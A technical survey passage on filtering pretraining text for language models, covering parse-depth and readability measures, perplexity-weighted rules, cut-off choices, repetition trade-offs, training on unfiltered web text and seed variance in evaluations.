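Parsers return a tree even for text that has no grammar. A website menu with 40 one-word entries becomes 40 sentences of depth 0 if the sentence splitter breaks at line breaks, or one 40-word sentence with whatever depth the parser assigns if it breaks only at full stops. Source code and badly scanned pages have the same problem, so both very low and very high depths can come from junk text.

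Developers therefore have to clean the text before they parse it. Oba and colleagues deleted titles, sentences in other languages and anything longer than 300 characters. Güven, Rogers and van der Goot (2025, *Do Syntactic Categories Help in Developmentally Motivated Curriculum Learning for Language Models?*) removed the speakers' names from transcripts because the names made the parser less accurate. As a result, their models did worse on test questions that contained such names.

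### Flesch Reading Ease

Readability formulas estimate difficulty without a parser. Rudolf Flesch published one of the best known in 1948:

Flesch Reading Ease = 206.835 − 1.015 × (words / sentences) − 84.6 × (syllables / words)

Higher scores mean easier text. Scores above 60 usually count as easy and those below 50 as hard. The dog sentence has only one-syllable words, so it scores 206.835 − 7.105 − 84.6, or 115.1. Splitting it in two raises the score only to 118.7. Replacing "cat" with "kitten" in the original would lower the score by 12.1 points, more than three times the gain from splitting.

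The Flesch Reading Ease formula would give a text the same score if its words were in random order. It also gives misleading scores for pages without full stops. A 300-word list with an average of 1.5 syllables per word counts as a single sentence and scores −225, far below any ordinary prose.

*Readability ≠ Learnability* (Lee and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2025) compared several kinds of measure with teachers' difficulty ratings of about 5,000 passages. Measures based on parsing agreed least with the teachers, classic readability formulas agreed more, and language models acting as judges agreed most. Difficulty also depends on more than sentence structure. *Readability Reconsidered* (2025) analysed 897 human judgements and found that information content and topic strongly affect how easy people find a text.

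Readability formulas need almost no compute, which is useful in a filter, and GneissWeb uses a readability limit as one of its conditions. But text that people find easy to read isn't necessarily better or worse training data.

### Fourteen rules weighted by perplexity

*Text Quality-Based Pruning for Efficient Training of Language Models*, by a team at Meta, combines parser-based checks with simple counts. The team split documents into lines and applied 14 yes-or-no rules to each. Most resemble the C4 and Gopher rules, such as requiring final punctuation or at least two stop words. Three others check for a noun, an object and a determiner (a word such as "the" or "every").

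The last rule concerns "text complexity", which the main text describes as a measure of parse-tree depth and structure. But the appendix only requires at least one link from an object, and sets no minimum or maximum depth.

To weight the rules, the team ran a pretrained model on all the text and on the part that passed each rule:

wᵢ = max(0, (PPL_all − PPLᵢ) / PPL_all)

Suppose the perplexity of all the text is 40. A rule whose passing lines have a perplexity of 30 gets a weight of 0.25, a rule with 38 gets 0.05, and a rule with 44 gets 0, so it has no effect. A line's score is the total weight of the rules it passes divided by the total weight of all the rules. A document's score is the average of its lines' scores, with longer lines counting for more.

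The team then trained four kinds of small model from scratch. Dropping the lowest-scoring 40% of OpenWebText, a collection of pages linked from Reddit, raised average accuracy on 14 tasks by 0.9 points and made training 42% faster. On Wikipedia, dropping 20% raised accuracy by 0.8 points. Scoring 10,000 lines took 26.41 seconds on one processor core. If a line averages 20 tokens, scoring all 9 billion tokens of OpenWebText would take about 330 core-hours, which is practical at this scale.

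This method uses perplexity both to choose its 14 rules from more than 50 candidates and to weight them. Perplexity is a questionable guide, since models trained on low-perplexity text did worse than models trained on randomly selected text in Ankner and colleagues' experiments. Some of the weights may also reflect line length. Very short lines typically have high perplexity, so a rule that removes them will look good whatever they contain. The damage is limited because a line's own perplexity doesn't affect its score, so a high-perplexity sentence can still pass all 14 rules.

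The models trained on filtered text were worse at predicting held-out text from the original datasets. As more text was pruned, their perplexity on this held-out text rose slowly up to the best level of pruning, then faster. Ankner and colleagues also found better task scores alongside worse held-out perplexity.

The experiment provides little evidence about sentence structure because the team never tested any rule alone, including the complexity rule. They also compared the filtered data only with the full data, not with a random 60% of it. And they chose the best pruning levels using the same tasks on which they reported the gains.

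### Grammatical complexity in financial text

Ying and colleagues put more weight on grammar. They studied continual pretraining, in which developers further train a pretrained model on text from one field. They wanted to select the best 2 billion tokens from a pool of 10 billion tokens of Chinese financial reports, news and research papers.

Each document received five scores. Two are the mean dependency distance and the mean depth of its sentences. The other three are Shannon entropies, which measure the variety of the document's content words, parts of speech and types of grammatical link. A document that used only one type of link would have a link entropy of 0.

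The team combined the scores by rescaling each so that the lowest value in the pool became 0 and the highest became 1, then averaging them. This scaling is sensitive to parser errors. If most documents had a mean depth between 2 and 7 but one broken page had 50, nearly all would fall within about a tenth of the scale, and depth would hardly affect the average. In the sample the team plotted, however, depth ranged only from 0 to about 8.

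Selecting only the highest-scoring documents could limit the training data to a narrow range of very complex text. The team therefore filled part of the token budget with the highest-scoring documents and the rest by weighted random sampling from the remaining documents. Each remaining document's chance of selection was proportional to the share of the remaining tokens in documents with the same or a lower score.

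Suppose the hard cut fills 40% of the 2-billion-token budget. It selects the top 0.8 billion tokens, leaving 1.2 billion to draw from the remaining 9.2 billion. Documents just below the cut have about a 26% chance of selection, a document in the middle of the remainder has 13%, and one at the tenth percentile has 2.6%. In a separate test of different splits, 40% worked well on financial questions, and both extremes did worse. Scores on one general-knowledge test were highest with the hard cut alone.

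The team continued training Llama-3.2-1B, a 1-billion-parameter model, on each selection. The table shows the scores on a Chinese finance test and a test of in-context learning (copying text and picking up rules from examples in the prompt), and the average over these two tests and three general ones.

| Further training on | Finance | In-context learning | Average of five tests |
|---|---|---|---|
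| Nothing | 22.4 | 43.6 | 30.0 |
| All 10 billion tokens | 28.0 | 38.5 | 29.7 |
| Random 2 billion | 26.3 | 38.9 | 29.2 |
| Highest part-of-speech entropy | 27.1 | 35.0 | 29.5 |
| Highest perplexity | 27.7 | 36.5 | 29.6 |
| Five grammatical measures | 29.7 | 35.1 | 30.5 |

On finance, the grammatical measures beat perplexity by 2 points and the full pool by 1.7. The in-context learning score fell from 43.6 to 35.1, almost 4 points lower than with random text. The overall average was barely higher than the original model's. Two of the general tests are not very informative, because every model scored between 26 and 30 on them and guessing gives about 25.

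The gain almost disappeared with a second model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, which was already good at Chinese. It scored 38.34 on finance before further training and 38.52 after training on the grammatical selection. Training on random text lowered the score to 36.71, so selection prevented some harm. Even with selection, the model's average over the five tests fell from 45.32 to 43.17.

The grammatical score seems to capture something that perplexity misses, since the correlation between the two was only 0.05 in a sample of 1,000 documents. It isn't clear what it captures. The team didn't test the five measures separately, so depth may have contributed a lot or nothing. The entropy of content words rises with document length (a correlation of 0.69), while mean depth does not (−0.04). The selection may also have favoured analytical reports over short notices, in which case the type of document could explain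 the benefit. The paper gives no margins of error.

### The same content in simpler language

A researcher can separate grammar from content by changing how a text is written while keeping its meaning. Velasco and Roque (2025), in *Rethinking the Role of Text Complexity in Language Model Pretraining*, did this with 2 billion tokens of educational web pages. They had the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 rewrite each paragraph in simpler language, and removed a paragraph from both versions if the rewriting failed. Both versions also lack long tables and lists.

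The simplified version had 1.71 billion tokens and about half as many different words as the original. Its sentences were generally shorter and shallower, and its Flesch scores were higher. The two researchers trained models of six sizes, each for one pass over one of the versions. In the table, the first number in each cell is for the original text and the second is for the simplified one.

| Parameters | Seven language tasks, after fine-tuning | Grammar | World knowledge | School science |
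|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 million | 67.4 / 67.1 | 55.9 / 57.5 | 52.8 / 52.7 | 33.3 / 31.9 |
| 58 million | 67.9 / 68.3 | 59.0 / 62.2 | 52.7 / 53.8 | 39.1 / 33.6 |
| 79 million | 68.9 / 68.8 | 60.5 / 61.6 | 54.1 / 53.1 | 38.8 / 38.1 |
| 124 million | 68.9 / 69.7 | 62.6 / 63.3 | 54.1 / 54.0 | 38.1 / 38.9 |
| 256 million | 69.8 / 70.3 | 62.6 / 63.7 | 56.2 / 55.1 | 42.1 / 38.8 |
| 500 million | 71.2 / 70.8 | 61.9 / 63.8 | 56.7 / 54.9 | 41.0 / 34.0 |

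After fine-tuning, scores for the simplified and original text differed by at most 0.8 points, and neither was consistently better. Without fine-tuning, the simplified text gave better grammar scores at every size, while the original gave better scores on world knowledge and school science at five sizes out of six. The grammar result is less certain, because on a larger grammar test each version gave better scores at three sizes.

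The original text's advantage on knowledge may not come from its sentence structure. Simplification also drops details and replaces rare words, and the model doing the rewriting can introduce mistakes, so even this experiment doesn't isolate the effect of syntactic depth. The result still counts against a general rule that deeper or harder text is better training data. *Different Corpora, Different Skills?* (2026) found a similar trade-off between two small natural corpora, where changing the corpus shifted a model's strengths and neither corpus was better overall.

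An earlier experiment had pointed to a clear advantage for difficult text. In *Corpus Complexity Matters in Pretraining Language Models*, Agrawal and Singh (2023) built five corpora of 104 to 120 million tokens from Wikipedia and a collection of books, using Flesch Reading Ease to identify easy and hard texts. They trained a BERT model on each corpus and fine-tuned it on eight language tasks. The model trained on a mix of Wikipedia and books, mostly hard but with some easy text, performed best, and the model trained on only the easiest books performed worst.

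These corpora differed in much more than difficulty. The best-performing one covered both encyclopedia topics and fiction, and had 436,000 different words against 258,000 in the easy books. It also shared the most vocabulary with the test data, and that overlap correlated closely with performance. With only five corpora, the experiment can't separate the effect of difficulty from that of topic or vocabulary. Velasco and Roque make the same criticism, which is why they kept the content fixed.

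Earlier work had shown that very small models could write coherent stories when trained only on simple children's stories. To find out whether simplicity was the reason, Lee and Berg-Kirkpatrick had a language model write a billion tokens of stories for small children and another billion, with words such as "verisimilitude", for college-educated readers. They then trained models with 262,000 to 33 million parameters on each set.

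The models learned to write coherently from either set of stories, and they learned faster from the difficult ones. Models of the same size trained on ordinary web text struggled to write coherently. Lee and Berg-Kirkpatrick found that the number of different n-grams in a dataset predicted how learnable it was better than its readability did. Stories written from a template repeat many phrases, whatever their reading level. These results don't justify choosing repetitive data, because the models were coherent only on text like their own training stories.

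Simplified text may be most useful when a developer has run out of other text. In *Beyond Repetition*, Roque and Velasco (2025) compared training twice on the original paragraphs with training once on the originals and once on simplified versions. Mixing the two versions evenly raised a 256-million-parameter model's average score after fine-tuning on five tasks from 73.9 to 75.7. A 124-million-parameter model gained only 0.2 points from the even mix, and slightly more when it saw the simplified text first.

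### Small corpora sorted or filtered by grammar

Several groups have tested measures of sentence structure on data from the BabyLM Challenge, a contest to train models on about as many words as a child hears. Oba and colleagues sorted the sentences in about 10 million words of text by dependency depth and trained a model on the shallow ones first. It averaged 45.81 over three sets of tests, compared with 47.91 for a model trained on the same sentences in random order. Sorting by number of tokens lowered the average further, to 42.59.

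Cleaning the text had a larger effect, raising the score of the randomly ordered version from 44.80 to 47.91. These differences are uncertain because the group didn't repeat the runs with different random seeds, and just changing the number of blocks in the sorted data moved the average by about 3 points.

Güven and colleagues kept only sentences that fitted a known grammatical pattern. A linguist wrote roughly 300 patterns for 13 kinds of construction, such as questions and relative clauses. The patterns matched 71% of the sentences in a collection of conversations with children. Many of the unmatched sentences contained stutters and false starts. Across the whole BabyLM dataset, the filter kept 77 million of 131 million tokens.

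A model trained on the smaller set took 40% fewer steps and did about as well as one trained on everything. It scored 71.1 on the main grammar test, against 70.2, and 41.2 on keeping track of objects in a story, against 20.7. It did worse on an extra set of grammar questions (53.0 against 57.7), mainly because the speakers' names were missing. Sorting the selected sentences from simple to complex added little apart from a closer match to human reading times.

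The group didn't train a model on a random 77 million tokens, so the experiment can't show whether selecting text with the patterns gave better data or whether the full dataset was larger than the model needed. The patterns would also be hard to apply to a web crawl, since they cover only English and took an expert to write.

A second experiment suggests that a filter shouldn't keep only the simplest sentences. The group trained each model on 2 million tokens of a single construction and measured its perplexity on the others. The model trained on basic subject-verb sentences had a perplexity above 11,000 on every other construction. The one trained on sentences with linked clauses, such as "I run because I like it", averaged 962. Many of the subject-verb sentences were single words or fragments, which probably explains part of the gap.

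## Setting cut-offs and deciding how much to remove

A parser, compressor or reference model gives each document a score. The developer still has to decide which scores lead to removal and how much text to discard.

### From a score to a decision

Pipelines use scores to select documents in several ways. A fixed threshold removes every document on one side of a chosen value, as the Gopher rules do. A percentile cut ranks the documents and keeps a chosen share. A cut at both tails removes a chosen share from each end of the ranking. A cut by distance from the median removes the documents whose scores are farthest from it in either direction. Weighted sampling selects each document with a probability that depends on its score, so some low-scoring documents are kept.

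Suppose ten web pages have perplexities of 4, 18, 22, 26, 30, 34, 41, 55, 90 and 600. The page with a perplexity of 4 repeats a menu many times, and the page with a perplexity of 600 is garbled. The last column of the table repeats the exercise with every score doubled, as might happen if the developer switched to a weaker reference model.

| Method | Scores removed | Scores removed after doubling |
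|---|---|---|
| Fixed threshold: keep below 50 | 55, 90, 600 | 52, 60, 68, 82, 110, 180, 1,200 |
| Percentile: keep the lowest 80% | 90, 600 | 180, 1,200 |
| Both tails: drop 10% at each end | 4, 600 | 8, 1,200 |
| Distance from the median: keep the nearest 80% | 90, 600 | 180, 1,200 |

The fixed threshold removes three pages before the doubling and seven after it. Removing more pages is right if the pages have become worse, but not if only the scale has changed. The percentile cut removes two pages both before and after, but it would also remove two from a batch of ten good pages.

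The distance method keeps the repeated menu because it measures distance on the raw perplexity scale. The menu's score of 4 is only 28 below the median of 32, while 90 is 58 above it. Perplexity can't fall below 1 but has no upper limit, so raw distances mostly catch high scores. Taking logarithms first fixes this. The menu's score is then a factor of 8 from the median and 90 only a factor of 2.8, so the method removes the texts scoring 4 and 600.

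A percentile of documents also differs from a percentile of tokens. Removing the fifth of pages with the highest perplexity might remove only a twentieth of the text if those pages are mostly short.

For weighted sampling, Gao (2021), in *An Empirical Exploration in Quality Filtering of Text Data*, uses a method from GPT-3, an OpenAI language model of 2020. Each document has a score s between 0 and 1. The program draws a random number from a Pareto distribution, in which small values are common and large ones rare, and keeps the document if the number exceeds 1 − s. If the distribution starts at 0 (with one that starts at 1, every document would pass), the chance of keeping a document is

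P(keep) = (2 − s)^−α

With α = 3, a document that scores 0.9 has a 75% chance of being kept, one that scores 0.5 has a 30% chance and one that scores 0 has a 12.5% chance. With α = 8, the chances are 47%, 4% and 0.4%. To use this method with perplexity or compression ratio, a developer has to convert the statistic to a scale from 0 to 1, for example by using each document's rank.

### Two cut-offs from 2025

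A percentile cut-off can be calculated on different text from the text being filtered. Manoj, Rachamalla and colleagues (2025), in *BhashaKritika*, had language models write or translate about 560 billion tokens of text in ten Indian languages. To check fluency, they used a 5-gram model trained on 14.5 million samples from Wikipedia, web collections and earlier machine-written text. For each language, they removed generated text whose perplexity was above a cut-off, by default the 80th percentile on a held-out validation set.

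That cut-off would remove a fifth of the samples in the validation set. But the pipeline, which also checked for the wrong language, repeated phrases and other faults, removed only about 3% of the generated tokens. If the default applied throughout, the generated text was much easier to predict than the validation text. One likely reason is that the 5-gram model was trained partly on machine-written text. A percentile taken from one corpus acts as a fixed threshold on another, so it doesn't determine how much of the second corpus is kept.

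In *SynthCoder*, Yu, Yan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two code models to fill in missing code in the middle of a file, using files from popular repositories as training data. After applying more than 100 hand-written rules, they dropped the 5% of samples with the lowest perplexity and the 5% with the highest. They reasoned that a model has already mastered the samples it predicts very well, and that the samples it predicts very badly contain more errors.

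The argument about the low end works only if the developer scores the text with the model they are about to train. Low perplexity under a different model wouldn't show that the new model has already learned the text. Yu's group did score the data with each base model, and built a separate training set for each. In pretraining from scratch, the model hasn't learned anything yet, so the main reason to remove the low end is that it contains repetitive text.

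### Choosing rules by comparing two corpora

None of these methods determines which value to choose. Penedo and colleagues looked for cut-offs by comparing a better corpus with a worse one, a pair they found almost by accident. They had removed duplicates across 96 crawls, working from newest to oldest and dropping pages that closely resembled one they had already kept. This removed up to 90% of the text in the oldest crawls.

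About 31 billion tokens from one 2013 crawl survived deduplication. A model trained on them did worse than one trained on the removed text, once duplicates within that text had been taken out. The team inspected the surviving pages and found more advertisements, keyword lists and badly formatted text than in the removed pages. Good pages were probably more likely to be removed because they stay online for years and so had copies in later crawls.

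The team therefore had a better version of the crawl, with duplicates removed only within it, and a worse one, with duplicates removed across all crawls. They drew their 16 candidate cut-offs from histograms of these two versions. For example, the worse version had far more pages where less than 12% of lines ended in punctuation.

A histogram shows only that a range of values is more common in the worse corpus, and the pages in that range might still be useful. The team therefore tested the candidate rules on a crawl from 2019. For each version of the data, they trained two models with 1.71 billion parameters on different random samples of 28 billion tokens each, then averaged accuracy over both models and eight benchmarks. The table shows the three rules they kept and some of those they rejected.

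| A page stays if | Average accuracy | Tokens removed | Kept? |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 12% of lines end in punctuation | 42.85 | 10.14% | Yes |
| Few characters are in duplicate lines (limit 0.1 or 0.01, see below) | 42.78 | 12.47% | Yes |
| Fewer than 67% of lines are shorter than 30 characters | 42.65 | 3.37% or 3.73% | Yes |
| The most frequent 2-, 3- and 4-grams take up at most 13%, 8.7% and 7.9% of characters | 42.58 | 56.71% | No |
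| Lines average at least 9 words | 42.27 | 4.47% | No |
| Lines average at least 56 characters | 42.12 | 6.48% | No |
| As above, but removing only half of the failing pages | 42.93 | 3.24% | No |

The shares removed by each of the three rules add up to about 26%, but together the rules removed only 22%, so some pages break more than one rule. Using all three gave a gain of about 1%, and adding them still improved the results in longer runs of 350 billion tokens.

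The paper's main text and appendix give different figures for two of these cut-offs. The limit for duplicate lines is 0.1 in the main text and 0.01 in the appendix, and Blu-WERP uses 0.01. For short lines, the main text reports that a 67% limit removed 3.73% of tokens, while the appendix gives 3.37% for that limit and 3.73% for a limit of 69%.

The scores are also close together and seem noisy. Removing all the pages with short average lines gave 42.12, and removing half of them gave 42.93, the highest score of all. Variety might explain some of that 0.81 gap, but the datasets are very similar, and the gap is larger than the one between the best rule the team kept and most of those they rejected. Picking the best of 16 noisy results also tends to overstate the gain, so the combined runs are better evidence for the three rules than the rules' individual scores.

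Tightening a cut-off can sharply increase the amount of text removed. For example, the repeated-phrase rule removed only 0.30% of tokens in Blu-WERP with the original Gopher limits of 20%, 18% and 16%, but more than half in another dataset with the tighter limits in the table. The difference in datasets makes this comparison inexact, but a developer should plot the retention rate against the limit before choosing one.

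Penedo's team also considered how much text the C4 rules removed when choosing which to adopt. The rule that removes lines without final punctuation improved scores on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the right ending for a short passage, more than any other single C4 rule, but it removed about 30% of tokens. The team used the remaining C4 rules instead, because together they improved scores more than that rule did and removed only about 7% of tokens.

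### When a filter is too strict

A mild filter may help even when a stricter version of it does harm. Gao tested this with a classifier that separates ordinary Common Crawl pages from pages linked on Reddit, a crude sign that someone found them worth reading. Gao applied the sampling method described above with six values of α, discarding between 41% and 93% of documents, then built a 40-gigabyte training set with each value and trained 1.3-billion-parameter models on these sets.

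As the filter became stricter, average accuracy over 13 tasks rose and then fell. The strictest filter gave the best result on almost none of them. Every training set was the same size, so a shortage of text can't explain the decline. To reach that size, the strictest setting used nearly 600 gigabytes of raw text, if its documents were of average length, compared with about 70 for the mildest.

Gao suspects Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop working once people select for it. If the classifier's score reflects both quality and resemblance to articles people share on Reddit, a mild cut would mostly remove spam, which has neither. Once the spam is gone, the remaining differences in score would mostly reflect resemblance, so a stricter cut would start to remove good fiction and medical papers.

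To check this, Gao trained a second classifier to recognize text that resembles books. The share of book-like documents stayed nearly constant until the filter had discarded about 60% of the crawl, then dropped sharply. The share resembling medical abstracts started to drop earlier. The best strictness also differed between tasks, as expected if the filter removes some useful kinds of text sooner than others.

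The 60% figure is specific to that classifier and that crawl, but a text statistic can fail in the same way. A loose limit on perplexity under a Wikipedia model removes garbled pages, while a very strict one leaves little except encyclopedia-style prose. Strict rules can also undo improvements made earlier in a pipeline. When Gowtham and colleagues compared whole pipelines, Blu-WERP had an advantage after text extraction but lost most of it after applying its own rules.

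### The price of reading the same text again

Gao could always take more raw text to fill a training set. When the pool is limited, a strict filter also means training the model on the remaining text several times. The number of passes is the training budget in tokens divided by the number of tokens kept.

Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, measured what repeated reading is worth. They trained about 400 models with up to 9 billion parameters, mostly on C4, and fitted this formula:

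D′ = U + U · R* · (1 − e^(−R/R*))

U is the number of distinct tokens, and R is the number of repeats, which is the number of passes minus one. D′ is the amount of new text that would have been equally useful. The constant R* was estimated at about 15. Four passes over U tokens are therefore as useful as 3.7U tokens of new text, and no number of passes is as useful as more than 16U. In one comparison, a model trained for four passes on 44 billion tokens had a loss only 0.5% higher than a model trained for one pass on 178 billion tokens.

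The formula gives a rough estimate of the downside of stricter filtering. The table applies it to a pool of 100 billion tokens and a training budget of 400 billion.

| Retention rate | Distinct tokens | Passes | Equivalent new tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100 billion | 4 | 372 billion |
| 25% | 25 billion | 16 | 262 billion |
| 10% | 10 billion | 40 | 149 billion |
| 2% | 2 billion | 200 | 32 billion |

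To break even, the tokens that survive a 25% filter would have to be about 1.4 times as valuable as the pool's average token, and those that survive a 2% filter about 12 times. With a budget of 25 billion tokens, the 25% filter would cause no repetition, so even a slight improvement in the text would justify it. The calculation is approximate because it assumes all text loses value at the same rate.

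The same group also tested perplexity filtering. From 178 billion tokens of C4, they kept the quarter with the lowest perplexity under a model trained on Wikipedia, then trained models with 4.2 billion parameters on it for nearly two passes. This improved the average score on 19 language tasks. Removing every document that shared a 100-character passage with another left 21 billion tokens, and training on these for four passes did not help. Perplexity filtering helped more on a noisier dataset.

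Muennighoff and colleagues advise developers who are short of text to filter only noisy data. Dropping or loosening a perplexity filter frees text that would otherwise go unused. They also suggest adding code, which could make up half of the training data without lowering scores on language tasks.

The best strictness changes with the training budget, as shown most clearly by research on models that match images with captions. Goyal, Maini and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering*, compared training on all of a set of 128 million image-caption pairs with training on the 10% whose captions fitted best. After 128 million training examples, counting repeats, the model trained on the filtered set was ahead by an average of 7.5 percentage points across 18 tasks. After about 450 million, training without a filter became better. By then, the model trained on the filtered set had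 seen each pair more than 30 times.

The same reversal appeared with milder cuts. With 32 million training examples, keeping the top 10% to 20% worked best and keeping 40% worked worst. With 640 million, the order was reversed.

Their explanation gives each group of data its own starting usefulness b and its own half-life τ. After k earlier viewings, the usefulness is

b · (1/2)^(k/τ)

Suppose a good example starts with a value of 1, which halves every four viewings, and a mediocre one starts at 0.5. By the fifth viewing, the good example is worth no more than an unseen mediocre one, and after that new mediocre examples are the better choice. The figure of 450 million shouldn't carry over to language models, because the image models it came from learn by comparing examples with one another. The number of possible comparisons therefore grows with the square of the dataset's size, and the group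 expects larger pools to stay useful for longer.

A developer can decide how often to repeat each document as well as whether to keep it. Fang, Pouransari and colleagues (2025), in *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions*, set the number of copies by quality score. They found that documents with many duplicates in a filtered web dataset tended to be better than average, which fits what happened to the 2013 crawl in FineWeb. One of their rankings orders documents by the worse of two ranks, one for classifier score and one for number of duplicates, so a page ranked 10th and 900th comes after a page ranked 300th and 400th.

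The best way to cut trillions of tokens down to billions was to take the highest-scoring documents once each, since there were enough of them. When the pool was smaller, repeating good documents could beat using a more loosely filtered set. The experiments covered fairly small training budgets, so they don't settle what happens with very long training.

### Training with no filter

Mohri and colleagues studied long training directly, asking which dataset gives the lowest loss with unlimited compute. The five filters they applied to their 670-million-token sample of Common Crawl are all used to build DCLM-Baseline, a strictly filtered public dataset.

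| Filter | Share kept | Tokens left |
|---|---|---|
| Stop words | 50.4% | 338 million |
| Repetition | 45.3% | 304 million |
| English only | 28.2% | 189 million |
| RefinedWeb: all of the above and similar rules | 13% | 87 million |
| DCLM-Baseline: RefinedWeb plus deduplication and a quality classifier | 2.1% | 14 million |

They trained models with 15 million to 1 billion parameters on each version, for up to 100 billion tokens, or about 150 passes over the raw sample. They measured loss on C4, educational web pages and machine-written textbook-style text. All three are cleaner than raw web pages, so the test did not favor the unfiltered sample.

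The raw sample gave the worst results with little compute but the best with the most compute, when the 1-billion-parameter model reached a loss of 3.37. The smallest model for which the raw sample overtook every filtered version had 330 million parameters, and this happened earlier with larger models.

The DCLM-Baseline version might have done worse only because it had so little text, at 14 million tokens, so the group repeated the test with 100 million tokens from that dataset, more than the RefinedWeb version had. The raw sample still did better with a large enough model and enough training.

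The point at which unfiltered text gives better results than filtered text depends on the size of the pool as well as the model. For the 1-billion-parameter model, Mohri and colleagues measured how long they had to train on the raw pool to beat the lowest loss achieved with any amount of training on RefinedWeb.

| Raw pool | Passes needed | Tokens read |
|---|---|---|
| 670 million tokens | about 1 | about 0.7 billion |
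| 2 billion tokens | about 3 | about 6 billion |
| 10 billion tokens | about 10 | about 100 billion |

A pool 15 times as large needs about 150 times as much training. Larger models need fewer passes over the data. A model with 80 million parameters overtook RefinedWeb on the smallest pool but showed no sign of doing so on the largest.

### Adding shuffled words and random strings

If raw web text helps large models, its worst pages may be harmless or even useful. To test this, Mohri and colleagues added shuffled web documents to the sample. They also tried a second kind of junk, made by inventing 10,000 words of three to eight random letters and stringing them together at random.

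Both kinds hurt the smallest model at every dose and hurt larger models less. The shuffled documents began to help the 330-million-parameter model only after about 11 billion tokens of training. The largest dose had not helped by the end of the experiment, but the group expected that it would with longer training.

A shuffled page keeps its vocabulary, so a model can still learn that "France" and "Paris" belong together. The comparison shows that adding shuffled pages can be better than adding none, but not that they are as good as intact ones. Shuffled pages also do some damage at the start of a document, where nothing yet indicates whether the text is shuffled. They no longer helped when the group measured loss only on each document's first token.

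Random strings carry no information about language, and the larger models mostly learned to distinguish them from other text. Adding 20% random strings slightly improved the results. The researchers suggest that the noise may reduce memorization, or that the spaces and word lengths resemble those of real text.

Text that looks normal but gives wrong answers is more likely to do harm. In an appendix, the group derives a formula for this case. Suppose a model answers a question according to the training examples most like it, and a share p of them give the right answer. A filter keeps a share c of the right examples and a share w of the wrong ones. The reduction in loss is then

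−ln(p + (1 − p) · w/c)

The filter helps only if w is smaller than c, meaning that it removes a larger share of the wrong examples than of the right ones. The group's check of web pages on astronomy (2.03 supporting documents for every 0.14 contradicting ones) gives p = 0.935. At that value, a filter that kept 40% of the right examples and 10% of the wrong ones would reduce the loss by 0.050, and a perfect filter would reduce it by 0.067. If only half of the examples were right before filtering, the first filter would reduce the loss by 0.47.

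A strict filter can also raise the loss, which would go up by 0.063 if the filter kept 1% of the right examples and 2% of the wrong ones. The formula uses only proportions, though, so it leaves out the benefit of having more text.

### Extrapolating to all of Common Crawl

Mohri and colleagues estimate that the full pool would overtake RefinedWeb at around 10³⁰ operations. They extrapolated from their crossing points in two ways, assuming 600 training tokens per parameter in one and four passes over the pool in the other, and got similar results. The largest training runs they cite used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, and they quote a forecast of 10²⁹ by 2030.

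This is a long extrapolation, because the full pool is 24,000 times as large as the largest one they tested. The two methods agree closely on total compute but imply very different models. Under the researchers' approximation that training takes 6 operations per parameter per token, 10³⁰ operations would train a model with about 170 trillion parameters at four passes over the pool. At 600 tokens per parameter, the same compute would train a model with about 17 trillion parameters over about 42 passes.

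Duplication would also increase with scale, because a small random sample contains few of the duplicates in the full pool. The pages date from before 2023, so little of the text comes from language models. The group trained only standard dense models, which use every parameter for every prediction, and expects that other designs might need more careful data selection. The projection also compares raw text only with RefinedWeb, so a milder filter might stay ahead of raw text for longer.

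The main results concern loss, which does not always track performance on tasks. The group also tested its models on three sets of questions about science, physical common sense and social situations, where the trends were roughly the same but much noisier. Ru, Xie and colleagues (2025) found in *Do we really have to filter out random noise in pre-training data* that random noise raised prediction loss by much less than its share of the training data, but could still lower performance on downstream tasks.

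Most developers are still limited by compute. On the 10-billion-token pool, the 1-billion-parameter model had to train on about 100 billion tokens, five times what the Chinchilla law recommends for its size, before raw text gave a better model than text filtered with the RefinedWeb rules. With less training, filtering gave the better model, and at 80 million parameters it did so however long training lasted.

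## Testing a filter by training models on what it keeps

The best cut-off varies with the pool, the model and the training budget, so a developer has to test a filter by training models on the text it keeps and on other text from the same pool. The models should differ only in their training documents, and those documents have to affect the results more than chance does.

### Setting up the comparison

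Random selection is the natural baseline, and Güven and colleagues' results were hard to interpret without it. If the pool is larger than the training budget, training without a filter already amounts to random selection. If the pool is smaller, the developer should also train a model on a random subset as large as the filtered one, so that both models train on their text the same number of times.

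Every model should train on the same number of tokens, since a fixed number of documents would give more text to a model whose filter favors long ones. The developer should test more than one model size, because Mohri and colleagues found that a filter can help a small model and hurt a larger one. The developer should also measure both held-out loss and benchmark scores, because filtering worsened the loss but improved the scores in Ankner and colleagues' experiments.

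### How much scores vary by chance

Two training runs on the same text end with different scores, because each starts from different random parameters and usually reads the text in a different order. A number called the seed controls both. *ReScraper* (2026), which presents a language model that cleans web pages, accounts for this variation by training a 400-million-parameter model five times on its own cleaned corpus and five times on a rival one, UltraX. It scores each run on CORE, a benchmark average on which 0 matches guessing and 1 is perfect.

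The averages were 0.1539 and 0.1416, with standard deviations of 0.0039 and 0.0036. Even the worst run on the new corpus beat the best run on UltraX. The team confirmed the difference with Welch's t-test, which divides the gap between two averages by its standard error:

t = (m₁ − m₂) / √(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂)

Here m is an average, s a standard deviation and n a number of runs. The result is 0.0123/0.00235, or about 5.2. If the two corpora were equally good, a gap this large would occur by chance less than once in a thousand experiments. With only one run on each corpus, a gap of 0.005 would be very weak evidence that one corpus is better, because two runs on the same text often differ by that much.

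Repeating a large training run takes a lot of compute, so *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) estimates the variation between runs by repeating only the last 10% of training. The team finished a model with 1.6 billion parameters three times, each time on different text. The average over ten tasks stayed between 55.5 and 55.7, but the score on ARC Easy, a set of school science questions, ranged from 73.8 to 75.1. This check probably understates the variation because the three runs shared the first 90% of their training. In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) trained models with 1 billion parameters from start to finish using three seeds, and the standard deviation on most tasks was as high as 2 points for some corpora.

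A single run also gives some idea of the noise, because scores rise and fall between checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training). For *Signal and Noise* (2025), Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues trained 20 models with 1 billion parameters. Ten differed only in their starting parameters and ten only in the order of the data. The tasks whose scores varied most between these models also had the most variable scores over the last checkpoints of a single run (R² of 0.82 and 0.86). On ARC Challenge, a harder set of science questions, scores varied by 1.7 points within the last 30 checkpoints of one run.

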